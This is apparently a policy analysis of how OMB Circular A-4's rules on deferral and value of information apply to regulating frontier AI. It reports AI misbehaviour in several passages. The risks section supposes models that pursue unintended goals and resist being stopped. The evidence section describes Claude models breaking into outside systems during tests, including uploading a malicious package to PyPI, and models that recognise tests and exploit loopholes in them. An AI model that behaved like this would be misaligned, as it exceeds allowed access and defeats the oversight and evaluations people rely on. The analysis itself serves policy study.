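# Waiting for Better Information or Acting Now: Frontier AI Rules under Circular A-4

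## What Circular A-4 says about delay

Circular A-4 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, to federal agencies on weighing the benefits and costs of a major rule. Most of it covers methods, such as what to compare a rule with, how to put a money value on a life saved, and how to discount future costs. A few paragraphs cover timing, for cases where an agency cannot yet tell whether a rule would do more good than harm but might be able to in a year or two. In those cases, OMB wants the agency to analyse delaying the decision as an option with its own benefits and costs.

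Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, puts regulators in this position. They worry that a model might help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon, or help an attacker break into the software that runs power grids and hospitals. A model that works for long stretches without supervision might also pursue goals its developers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it. Any of these could kill many people, which no later change of policy could undo. But a rule has downsides too. Companies must spend money on compliance, useful products may arrive late or never, and the agency may write the wrong safety measures into law. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely one is. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, calls this kind of ignorance a blind spot of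 cost-benefit analysis, because the techniques are much harder to use when analysts cannot put a probability on a harm with reasonable confidence. The group was writing about climate tipping points, but the difficulty is at least as great for frontier AI.

### Rules and their reviewers

A federal rule is a general requirement that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it, and it binds much as a statute does. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and publishes a final text. This commonly takes a year or more, so even if an agency decides to act immediately, the rule won't protect anyone until much later.

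Before an agency publishes a significant rule, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, reviews the rule and the analysis behind it. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, gives OIRA this role and requires a full regulatory analysis for the largest rules. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), its public list of rules under review, defines these as rules that have an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, or a material adverse effect on, for example, a sector of the economy, productivity, competition, jobs or public safety. The Biden administration raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but by July 2026 the list again gave it as $100 million. A binding safety duty on frontier developers would very probably meet this test, through either its cost or its effect on competition.

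In the analysis, the agency explains why the rule is needed and sets out a baseline, its best forecast of the world without the rule. It then estimates the benefits and costs of the rule and its alternatives. Jeffrey Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, confirmed in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that Executive Order 12866 remains the governing order, and told agencies to keep issuing rules only where they can reasonably determine that the benefits justify the costs. Another order, issued in February 2025, extended the review to most independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which had long been exempt, so an AI rule from one of them would now go through OIRA too.

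### The 2003 passage, step by step

OMB issued the current version of Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003. In the section on uncertainty, OMB says that an agency should consider more research before it starts a rulemaking if uncertainty has a significant effect on the conclusion about net benefits, which are benefits minus costs. This would apply to a rule that has positive net benefits under a high estimate of the danger but not under a low one. If an agency is very unsure what a rule's paperwork will cost but is still sure that the rule is worth having, this passage gives it no reason to wait. OMB's reason for the advice is that the costs of a wrong decision may outweigh the benefits of a faster one, especially where a rule calls for irreversible or large upfront investments. Irreversibility is the degree to which a cost or harm cannot be recovered after a change of course. For example, a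 developer that has built a hardened data centre to satisfy a rule cannot recover the construction costs when the agency repeals it.

An agency may go ahead all the same, but then it should explain itself. It should say why the cost of developing more information exceeds the value of that information, and OMB counts within the cost any harm that the public suffers because protection came late. So the agency has to defend a claim of this form:

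cost of research + expected harm during the wait > value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. For frontier AI, the first term is likely to be small, since a year of model testing costs little compared with the sums at stake on either side. Whether to wait or act now therefore depends almost entirely on the other two terms.

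The duty to explain why an agency did not wait applies only when the agency proposes a rule. An agency that waits does not have to justify the delay, because it writes no regulatory analysis without a proposed rule. The Circular is therefore much more effective at discouraging hasty rules than at discouraging needless delay.

When the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, OMB says the agency might consider deferral, which means putting off the decision on a rule for a stated period to learn more, and then deciding. OMB describes deferral as an explicit regulatory alternative, so an agency that lists it has to estimate what it would gain and lose by deferring, just as it does for a stricter or weaker version of the rule. The agency must weigh the benefits of delay against the costs of both the delay and the data gathering. OMB refers agencies to the formal tools of decision science for this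 calculation, without prescribing one.

The last step uses an idea from finance, the real option, which is the right but not the duty to act later. An oil company with a lease can drill this year or wait to see where the price goes, and the freedom to wait is worth money to it. A regulator has a similar option until it issues the rule. Under the 2003 text, this option has value if time will lower the uncertainty, either because events unfold or because somebody pays for research, and some of the costs of acting are irreversible. An agency that acts today gives up the option and should count its value as a cost of acting. Both conditions are necessary. A regulator who will know no more in 2028 than now gains nothing by waiting until then. And if developers could recover every dollar they had spent on compliance, the regulator could issue the rule, learn more, and repeal it at no loss.

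OMB ends the passage by warning that the burdens of delay, including harm to public health, safety and the environment, also need careful analysis. The passage uses the language of real options throughout and does not use the term "quasi-option value", which economists use for the gain someone can expect from future information only if they do not take an irreversible step now.

The irreversible costs that OMB names in the passage are upfront and sunk investments, which are costs of regulating. OMB includes harm from delay in the comparison but does not mention that this harm may also be irreversible. This omission matters for AI because an analyst who followed the passage mechanically would add a premium for the option to delay, but would give no similar credit to a rule that keeps a catastrophe from closing off every later choice. The text does not require that reading. Mass death is as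 irreversible as sunk investment, and an agency that says so and counts it is applying the Circular's own reasoning.

### The 2023 revision

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), which replaced the 2003 version on 9 November 2023, put more emphasis on the costs of delay. Like the earlier version, it recommends real-options analysis where irreversibility is material, but its examples are an exhaustible resource and an endangered species, which may be lost without a rule. OMB wrote that the costs of delaying a rule's effects "may be especially high when regulating to protect against irreversible harms". A rule that preserves a natural resource today may also preserve uses of it that nobody has thought of yet, and delaying the rule may destroy those options.

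The final text, issued in November, matches the April 2023 draft on this point. *Regulatory real options*, an essay from the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), a policy research group, quotes the draft passage, including the sentence on irreversible harms. OMB made only a small addition to the quoted lines. The draft advised agencies that lacked data to collect some as part of the regulatory action, and the final text adds that the purpose is to inform future analyses.

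That advice departs from 2003 more than it may seem to. In the 2003 passage research comes first and the rule afterwards. In 2023 OMB allowed for a rule that itself produces the missing data, as a duty on developers to report test results and accidents would. An agency following the later text could thus act and learn together, where the earlier one presents the two mainly as rivals for the same year. (The 2003 text does not forbid such a rule. It just does not suggest one at this point.)

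The 2023 passage gives agencies a better argument against waiting but no longer requires them to justify acting now. Its language is permissive: real-options analysis "may be useful", formal tools can be used "when appropriate", and an agency "may wish to consider" original research. It also concerns the timing of a rule's effects more than the timing of the decision, and an agency can delay those effects by adopting a rule now with a late compliance date.

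Changes elsewhere in the Circular would also have affected the calculation. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the final 2023 version set the default discount rate at 2 percent, while the 2003 version has agencies use 3 and 7 percent. A higher rate makes postponing costs more attractive. Postponing $100 million of compliance spending by a year saves about $6.5 million in present value at 7 percent and about $2 million at 2 percent. The treatment of effects abroad matters more than the discount rate. The economist Joseph Cordes, an official peer reviewer of the 2023 draft, notes that the 2003 text has agencies focus on benefits and costs to citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately, whereas the revision gave agencies more room to count them. Cordes (2026) supports separate reporting in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to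 Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. An AI catastrophe could also cause harm in other countries, and under the 2003 text the foreign part of the harm from delay stays out of the main total.

### Revocation, and the ten-for-one rule

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 had applied to most final rules for only one month when President Trump ordered its revocation. According to *U.S. Final Circular A-4* (2023), a notice from the Italian university LUMSA, it applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025. On 31 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14192, printed in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). In section 6(b), he told the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 Circular and reinstate the 2003 version.

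The 2003 version appears to have remained in place since. In February 2026, Cordes described it as restored and thought it was still useful but needed broadening. Calls that autumn to exempt tax and transfer rules from cost-benefit analysis suggest that the requirement was still in force. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026) announced an October event on a proposal for this exemption, and in late November Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) excerpted an essay arguing for the same change.

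Executive Order 14192 also affects delay, for reasons unrelated to the value of information. An agency that proposes a new rule must name at least ten existing rules for repeal, unless a law prevents it, and must offset the new rule's costs with savings from old ones. From fiscal year 2026, the OMB director also limits the total cost each agency may add. An agency with few old rules to repeal therefore has a reason to wait even where the comparison in Circular A-4 favours acting. Clark exempts advance notices of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks the public for evidence before it proposes a rule, so an agency can use one to gather information on frontier AI without first finding ten rules to repeal.

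The order exempts rules on national security, but Clark's guidance makes the exemption narrow. The agency's analysis must show that better national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For a rule with the force of law, the agency and OIRA must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip notice and comment, which in practice tends to mean an emergency. An agency that has just spent a year studying the matter will find it hard to argue that its AI rule meets that standard.

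### Federal action on frontier AI in December 2026

So far the federal government has dealt with frontier AI without issuing rules. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, which develops Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

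On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. The commitments are voluntary but now have deadlines. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

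Circular A-4 guides the analysis of agency rules, so it does not cover companies' promises to the White House. It does not cover acts of Congress either, but if Congress told an agency to write a rule on frontier AI, the Circular would guide the analysis of that rule, within any deadline the statute set. Export controls are a mixed case because Executive Order 12866 excludes most rules on military and foreign affairs but covers those on the import and export of non-defence goods and services. A general export rule for AI models could therefore need an analysis, while an instruction to a single company would not.

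In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report regularly on their training runs and safety tests. This is the closest thing to a federal rule on the subject. The proposal implemented an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. No agency appears to have proposed a rule on catastrophic risk from frontier AI since then. If an agency plans to, the first public sign should come in the Unified Agenda, the government's published schedule of planned rules, because Executive Order 14192 bars agencies from issuing a rule missing from the latest edition unless a law requires it or the OMB director has approved it in writing.

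## Defining deferral and the options it competes with

Circular A-4 calls for an agency to estimate what it would gain or lose by waiting, but leaves the agency to work out what it would do in the meantime. Before it can make the estimate, the agency has to settle how long the wait will last, what research it will do, how much it will spend, when it will decide, and what will protect the public until then.

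Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency defers a frontier AI rule from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2028. It spends $40 million testing whether the latest models help untrained people make a dangerous pathogen, and it promises to publish a decision at the end of the year whatever the tests show. An analyst can then consider how much harm could occur during the 12 months, what the agency could learn from the tests, and the $40 million cost of learning it. The promise to decide matters because the agency could otherwise easily use an inconclusive study to justify a second one.

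Interim protections are harder to arrange. A binding federal duty would need a rule, which would come too late to protect anyone during a one-year deferral. The agency therefore has to rely on what it can do without a rule, such as putting safety terms in government contracts or negotiating testing agreements with developers. It should count only the protection these measures add to what would happen anyway. Six companies have already agreed under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, so the agency should not count those auditors as an interim protection.

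At first, deferral looks the same as inaction, since developers have no new duties in either case. The economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, quoted in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's essay on real options, argue that the choice about a new technology is always between adopting it now and deferring the decision, not between adopting and rejecting it. A regulator could likewise describe its inaction as deferral, because it can always return to a rule next year. But an agency that funds no research and sets no date to revisit the rule has little reason to expect that it will know more next year or look again. An analyst should score that as having no rule, with no credit for future information.

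Deferral and having no rule are also accounted for differently. Having no rule is the baseline, so its net benefit is zero by definition. Deferral costs the research budget and brings the chance of a better-informed rule later. Harm during the wait would also occur with no rule, so it does not lower deferral's net benefit. Adopting a rule at once would prevent some of this harm, which is a benefit of the immediate rule. An analyst who also subtracts the prevented harm from deferral counts it twice.

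### The options

Deferral competes with five other options. They differ most in what happens if the agency does nothing more, which matters because agencies often run late.

| Option | Developers' duties at the start | If the agency does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | Still none |
| Deferral | None, apart from interim protections | The decision date passes and there is still no rule |
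| Permanent rule | Full | Duties continue, whatever anyone learns |
| Repealable rule | Full | Duties continue, though the agency could withdraw them |
| Rule with a sunset clause | Full | Duties end on a set date |
| Rule with a trigger | None, or light ones | Duties start or tighten if a measurable event occurs |

The permanent rule is a simplification, since an agency can usually repeal a rule that it had the power to issue. Repeal requires another rulemaking and reasons that will stand up in court, and the permanent rule represents cases where this process is too slow or contentious to rely on. It is also a useful benchmark, because the difference between its score and the repealable rule's score is the value of being able to withdraw the rule.

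For a fair comparison, all four kinds of rule should impose the same duties, such as testing before release, protecting the model against theft and reporting serious incidents. If the permanent rule required all three and the sunset version required only reporting, the sunset version might score better because its duties were lighter, and the analyst would wrongly credit the expiry date. Circular A-4 also has agencies consider stricter and weaker requirements, but that is a separate comparison.

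### The baseline

Even without a new federal rule, some safety measures already apply to frontier AI. Leading developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, though they can rewrite these frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this practice into law. The largest developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. A federal rule that required only frameworks and incident reports would therefore change little, and its benefits and costs would be small. A rule that required independent tests, or let an agency block a release, would change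 much more.

The state laws may not last, however. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A Senate draft from September goes further on both preemption and federal regulation. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the new Congress could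 bring a federal standard.

The 2003 Circular suggests using more than one baseline where several are reasonable and the choice makes a large difference. Here an agency should use at least two, one with the state laws in force and one without them. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the same federal rule would achieve more and cost more.

A new statute would also complicate the choice of baseline, because an agency might write a rule that partly repeats the statute. Hay and Xie (2023), who compared the 2003 Circular with the draft of its replacement, explain that when much of a rule restates a statute, the 2003 text recommends measuring the rule's effects against the world before the statute. If the agency can separate the parts where it has discretion, it may measure those against the world with the statute in place. Timing would usually be one of those parts, unless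 Congress had set a deadline.

Technology will also keep changing with or without a rule. The 2003 Circular warns that an agency which assumes static technology, when change is likely, will overstate both the benefits and the costs of its rule. For example, if developers would have built better safeguards by 2030 anyway, the agency should not attribute the benefits or costs of those safeguards to the rule. With frontier AI, assuming static technology could as easily lead an agency to understate the harm that a rule could prevent, because the models are becoming more capable as well as better protected. According to Hay and Xie, the 2023 draft said that the baseline should reflect a harm that people expect to become more severe. The 2003 Circular calls for the best forecast of the world without the rule, which should lead an agency to do the same.

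### How long a deferral lasts in practice

If an agency decides to regulate at the end of a one-year deferral, the public still has no protection until the agency has written the rule and developers have had time to comply.

A study by the advocacy group Public Citizen found that agencies took an average of 2.4 years to complete economically significant rules, and 3.8 years for those finished in 2016, according to Safety+Health's news report *Public Citizen*. A binding frontier AI rule would probably be economically significant. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration averaged 12 years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports almost four years for the Environmental Protection Agency and notes that the time is counted from when a rule first appears in the government's regulatory agenda.

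Advance notices are an attractive way to gather evidence on AI because the ten-for-one order exempts them, but rules that begin with one tend to take longer. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that economically significant rules that began with an advance notice took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one. The notices may not cause the delay, though. Legal Planet points out that agencies may use them for rules that are already complicated or contentious.

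Other counts vary widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that a few very slow rules give a misleading impression. It reports a median of 401 days from initial notice to final publication, with 46 percent of the rules taking less than a year. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Cato starts counting when the agency proposes a rule, after much of the work is done, and because extreme cases barely affect a median.

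A major rule generally cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it. GAO explains that this wait gives Congress time to consider the rule. The timeline below starts on 1 January 2027 and adds this wait to Public Citizen's average of 2.4 years, or 29 months. The 12-month study and the six months for compliance are invented.

| Stage | Rule now | Study first, then rulemaking | Study during rulemaking |
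|---|---|---|---|
| Study | None | 12 months | 12 months, in parallel |
| Rulemaking | 29 months | 29 months | 29 months |
| Wait before taking effect | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Time to comply | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 37 months | 49 months | 37 months |
| Full protection begins | February 2030 | February 2031 | February 2030 |

At this pace, even an agency that acts immediately protects nobody until 2030. The third plan is just as fast, as long as drafting takes more than a year. Subtracting Cato's 13 months from Public Citizen's 29 suggests that agencies spend about 16 months on a rule before they propose it, though this is only a rough estimate because the two samples differ. If it is about right, an agency could study for a year while drafting the rule, then decide whether to propose it, and lose no time unless the results forced it to restart the draft. It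 would need to list the rule in the Unified Agenda at the outset. It would also waste some staff time if the study showed that the rule was unnecessary, but that loss seems small compared with a year of lost protection.

Agencies can move faster in an emergency. GAO counted 55 rules that agencies expedited in response to COVID-19, and for 41 of them the agencies claimed good cause to skip the usual steps. An agency might do the same after an AI disaster, but the harm it had hoped to prevent would already have happened.

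### The spaceflight learning period

Congress has already deferred safety regulation of a young and dangerous industry, commercial human spaceflight. In 2004 it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing rules to protect the people aboard commercial spacecraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), this "learning period" was originally due to end on 1 October 2012. Congress extended it to 2015, then to October 2023, then several times by a few months, and in December 2024 to 1 January 2028. If that date holds, the ban will have lasted 23 years instead of the eight originally planned.

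The law still required companies to tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and the FAA kept its power to protect people on the ground. Under an accident exception, the FAA could also propose rules if a design feature or operating practice had killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or had contributed to an event that put them at high risk. Only one event qualified, the 2014 test-flight crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed one crew member and injured another. The exception did not require the FAA to act, and the agency issued no new rules. The accident investigators had not recommended any.

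Regulators learned less than the name suggests. They had little to observe for a long time, because companies made only 15 licensed or permitted flights with people aboard from 2004 to 2020, compared with 27 between January 2021 and June 2024. Congress did not ask for measures of the industry's readiness for regulation until 2015, 11 years into the ban. The FAA produced a set in 2017, but the research organisation RAND concluded in 2023 that they were too vague for a valid assessment and had no targets. RAND also did not find that the ban had helped the industry develop voluntary safety standards, and the FAA thought the lack of rules might have held those standards back. GAO describes the ban's purpose as limiting regulatory burdens on an emerging industry, which may explain why Congress did so little at first to organise the learning.

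The operators on the FAA's advisory committee unanimously called the learning period crucial to a safe industry, and a SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze the technology at an early stage and keep out safer designs. An agency should count this as a cost of regulating early, but the cost would exist even if regulators learned nothing from the delay.

The end of the ban will not bring immediate protection either. In 2023 the FAA expected to publish a final rule about five years after it began consulting industry that April.

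Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Space passengers choose to board after reading about the risks, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no say. Also, an agency that defers a rule voluntarily can change course early if the news is bad, but the FAA had to wait for Congress, apart from the accident exception.

### Proposals for an AI learning period

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a research group that favours free markets and limited government, cites the spaceflight ban as a precedent for AI. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he asks Congress to limit new AI-specific requirements at the federal, state and local levels for a set period. At a minimum, states could not regulate the capabilities of frontier models. Existing laws would still apply, including those on consumer protection,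 civil rights and product recalls. Thierer expects the pause to give small companies and open-source developers room to grow, and policymakers time to find out which problems need new rules. Dickinson and Frazier similarly argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025) that the best policy comes from experience and that regulating early cuts this learning short.

Congress considered a version of the idea in 2025. A provision in a House bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (Frazier and Thierer, 2025, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

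More than 140 organisations, including universities and labour unions, had objected in an open letter that a moratorium would let AI companies build harmful systems without facing consequences. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* finds some truth in both positions and supports a much narrower ban. Thierer answers that existing law already covers the harms. This argument is somewhat persuasive for ordinary harms, such as fraud or discrimination, because a court can order compensation afterwards. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, which could kill so many people that no company could pay the compensation.

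Another objection is that pausing state rules limits what policymakers can learn. Thierer wants them to test predictions and policies before they write new rules, but they cannot test a policy that no state may adopt. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* suggests that policymakers may gain more by studying states' varied responses than by pausing them. For example, incident reports under SB 53 could supply some of the evidence that a federal agency would hope to gain by deferring.

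Thierer's precedents also suggest that a temporary ban may not stay temporary. They are the spaceflight ban and a 1998 ban on certain internet taxes, which Congress made permanent in 2016. The proposal includes no research task, budget or decision date, so an analyst could estimate the possible harm during the pause but would have little basis for estimating what anyone would learn from it.

The House draft of June 2026 is more modest and would override state laws for three years. At the average pace, however, a federal rule takes 37 months to protect anyone, so an agency would have to start work on the day the override began to have a rule working at about the time it ended. If the agency waited until the override ended to start, the public could go about six years without a federal rule, and the first three of those without the state laws either.

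## Whether waiting would teach anything that changes the decision

Before an agency defers a rule, it should ask what it could find out that would lead it to a different decision from the one it would make today. If it cannot name such a finding, the research may be interesting but the agency has no reason to wait for it. Economists put a number on this with the value of information:

value of information = expected payoff when choosing after the evidence − expected payoff of the best choice now

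An analyst calculates the first term by listing the results the research might produce, finding the agency's best choice after each one, and averaging the payoffs from those choices, weighted by the probability of each result.

This example uses the one-year deferral and $40 million study from the previous section, along with some more invented figures. The rule costs $1 billion. It prevents $4 billion in harm if the latest models would help untrained people make a dangerous pathogen, and none otherwise. The agency thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they would, so the rule's expected benefit is $1.2 billion and its expected net benefit is $200 million. Having no rule has a net benefit of zero, so an agency that had to choose today would adopt the rule.

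If the study could settle the question for certain, the agency would have a 30 percent chance of adopting the rule and gaining $3 billion. Otherwise it would drop the rule and lose nothing. The expected gain is $900 million, $700 million more than from deciding today. The agency would still have to subtract the cost of the study and whatever harm an earlier rule would have prevented.

With these figures, the rule is worth adopting whenever the chance of real danger is above 25 percent. A study that could move the agency's estimate no lower than 26 percent and no higher than 60 is therefore worth nothing, because the agency would adopt the rule either way. The study would also be worth nothing if the agency's leaders would refuse to regulate whatever it showed, though they might fund it anyway to look diligent. The agency can guard against this by writing down, before the study starts, which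 results would lead it to adopt the rule and which would lead it to drop it.

### What an agency would need to learn, and from where

In this example, the agency should drop the rule if it learns that the chance of real danger is below 25 percent, that compliance would cost more than $1.2 billion, or that the required safeguards work so poorly that they would prevent less than about $3.3 billion of harm.

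| Unknown | Time alone | Funded research | Deployment | The rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely severe harm is | Very little | Trials with people, tests of dangerous abilities | Misuse and near misses, often found late | Test results and incident reports that developers would otherwise keep private |
| Whether safeguards work | Very little | Attempts to break them | Breaches, if someone detects them | Audits, access for outside testers |
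| What compliance costs | Very little | Surveys of developers, quotes from auditors | Some spending under state laws and voluntary commitments | Actual spending on the required measures |

The agency would learn little from the passage of time alone because a year without a catastrophe is likely even if the danger is real. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent each year if the danger is real and zero if it is not. One quiet year would then lower the agency's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 30 percent to 29.6 percent. It would take 13 quiet years in a row to bring that estimate below 25 percent, assuming the models stay the same throughout.

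Regulators can learn more from deployment, because people misuse real products and safeguards fail in use. But for a catastrophic risk, the clearest evidence from deployment would be the catastrophe itself, so regulators have to learn from smaller incidents and judge how much worse they could have been.

Compliance costs are probably the easiest of the three to learn about. Developers know them best, but have a reason to quote high figures when facing a new rule. An agency can check some of these figures without waiting, because SB 53 already makes large developers spend money on safety frameworks, and the White House Accord will soon show what outside auditors charge. Cost is also less likely to decide the matter, because careful estimates of what an audit programme costs might differ by a factor of three, compared with a factor of 100 for the chance of a catastrophe.

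### The laboratory trial

The largest experiment so far on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology suggests how fast funded research can answer the question about danger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave half of them leading AI models and the internet, and the other half the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. The people who judged the results did not know which participants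 had used AI.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the other group. They also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

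The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that, by the researchers' own calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A result like this can still change an agency's decision, depending on the agency's initial estimate of the probability of real danger. Suppose that real danger means AI doubles a novice's odds, and that a study of this strength gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. If the study finds no effect, an agency that started at 30 percent should lower its estimate to about 22 percent, below the break-even point, and drop the rule. An agency that started at 40 percent would lower its estimate only to 31 percent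 and still adopt the rule, so the year and $40 million it spent on the study would not have affected its decision.

The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so the results took about six months to publish, on top of the planning and eight weeks in the laboratory. When the trial began, participants were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended. By February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed newer models as examples of the technology, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four months later METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model it had evaluated could do. Software is a different skill from biology,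 but the result shows how quickly the models in the trial became outdated. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

A finding that models have dangerous abilities also stays valid longer than a finding that they don't. If the 2025 models had clearly helped novices, later ones would almost certainly help them too. But the finding that the 2025 models gave little help is much weaker evidence about their successors. The agency in the example would adopt the rule if it had to decide now, so it can gain from waiting only by learning that the rule is unnecessary, and this is the kind of finding that goes out of date. If the agency dropped the rule in January 2028 because of tests on 2027 models, it would be relying on those tests for a period when developers were selling newer models. A programme that repeated the trial with each new generation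 of models would be more useful than a single study because it could show whether the effect was growing, and it could run without delaying the rule.

### Evidence that developers hold

Frontier AI companies already hold some of the most informative evidence on the technology. An agency could get that evidence sooner than it could run a trial if the companies agreed to share it or a rule required them to.

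In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), assessing the chance that its own models would cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

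A finding that risk is low because the models are limited gives an agency less reason to defer than the word "low" suggests, since the risk will stay low only as long as the models stay limited.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who had read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards. But their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also veto the review or cut any part of it, though it made no cuts.

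METR had much more access for a study it published two weeks later on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern and might be a reasonable safety concern too, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

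In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even people with access to private data could not say for certain whether the company had crossed its own threshold. An agency should therefore plan for a year of study to end without a clear answer.

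Developers can also be slow to learn what their own models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run without internet access but were set up wrongly. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Anthropic had found three of the incidents by July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which happened in January, only in August, while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

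That January incident went undiscovered for seven months, more than half of a one-year deferral, and an outside request for records led to its discovery. Safeguard failures can also go unnoticed for months. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to stop chemical and biological misuse. If a developer needs most of a year to notice such a gap, an agency that waits a year to learn of safeguard failures may hear of few, and it should not take this as a sign that the safeguards work.

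### Tests that models recognise

Much of what an agency could learn during a deferral would come from testing models before release. Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected.

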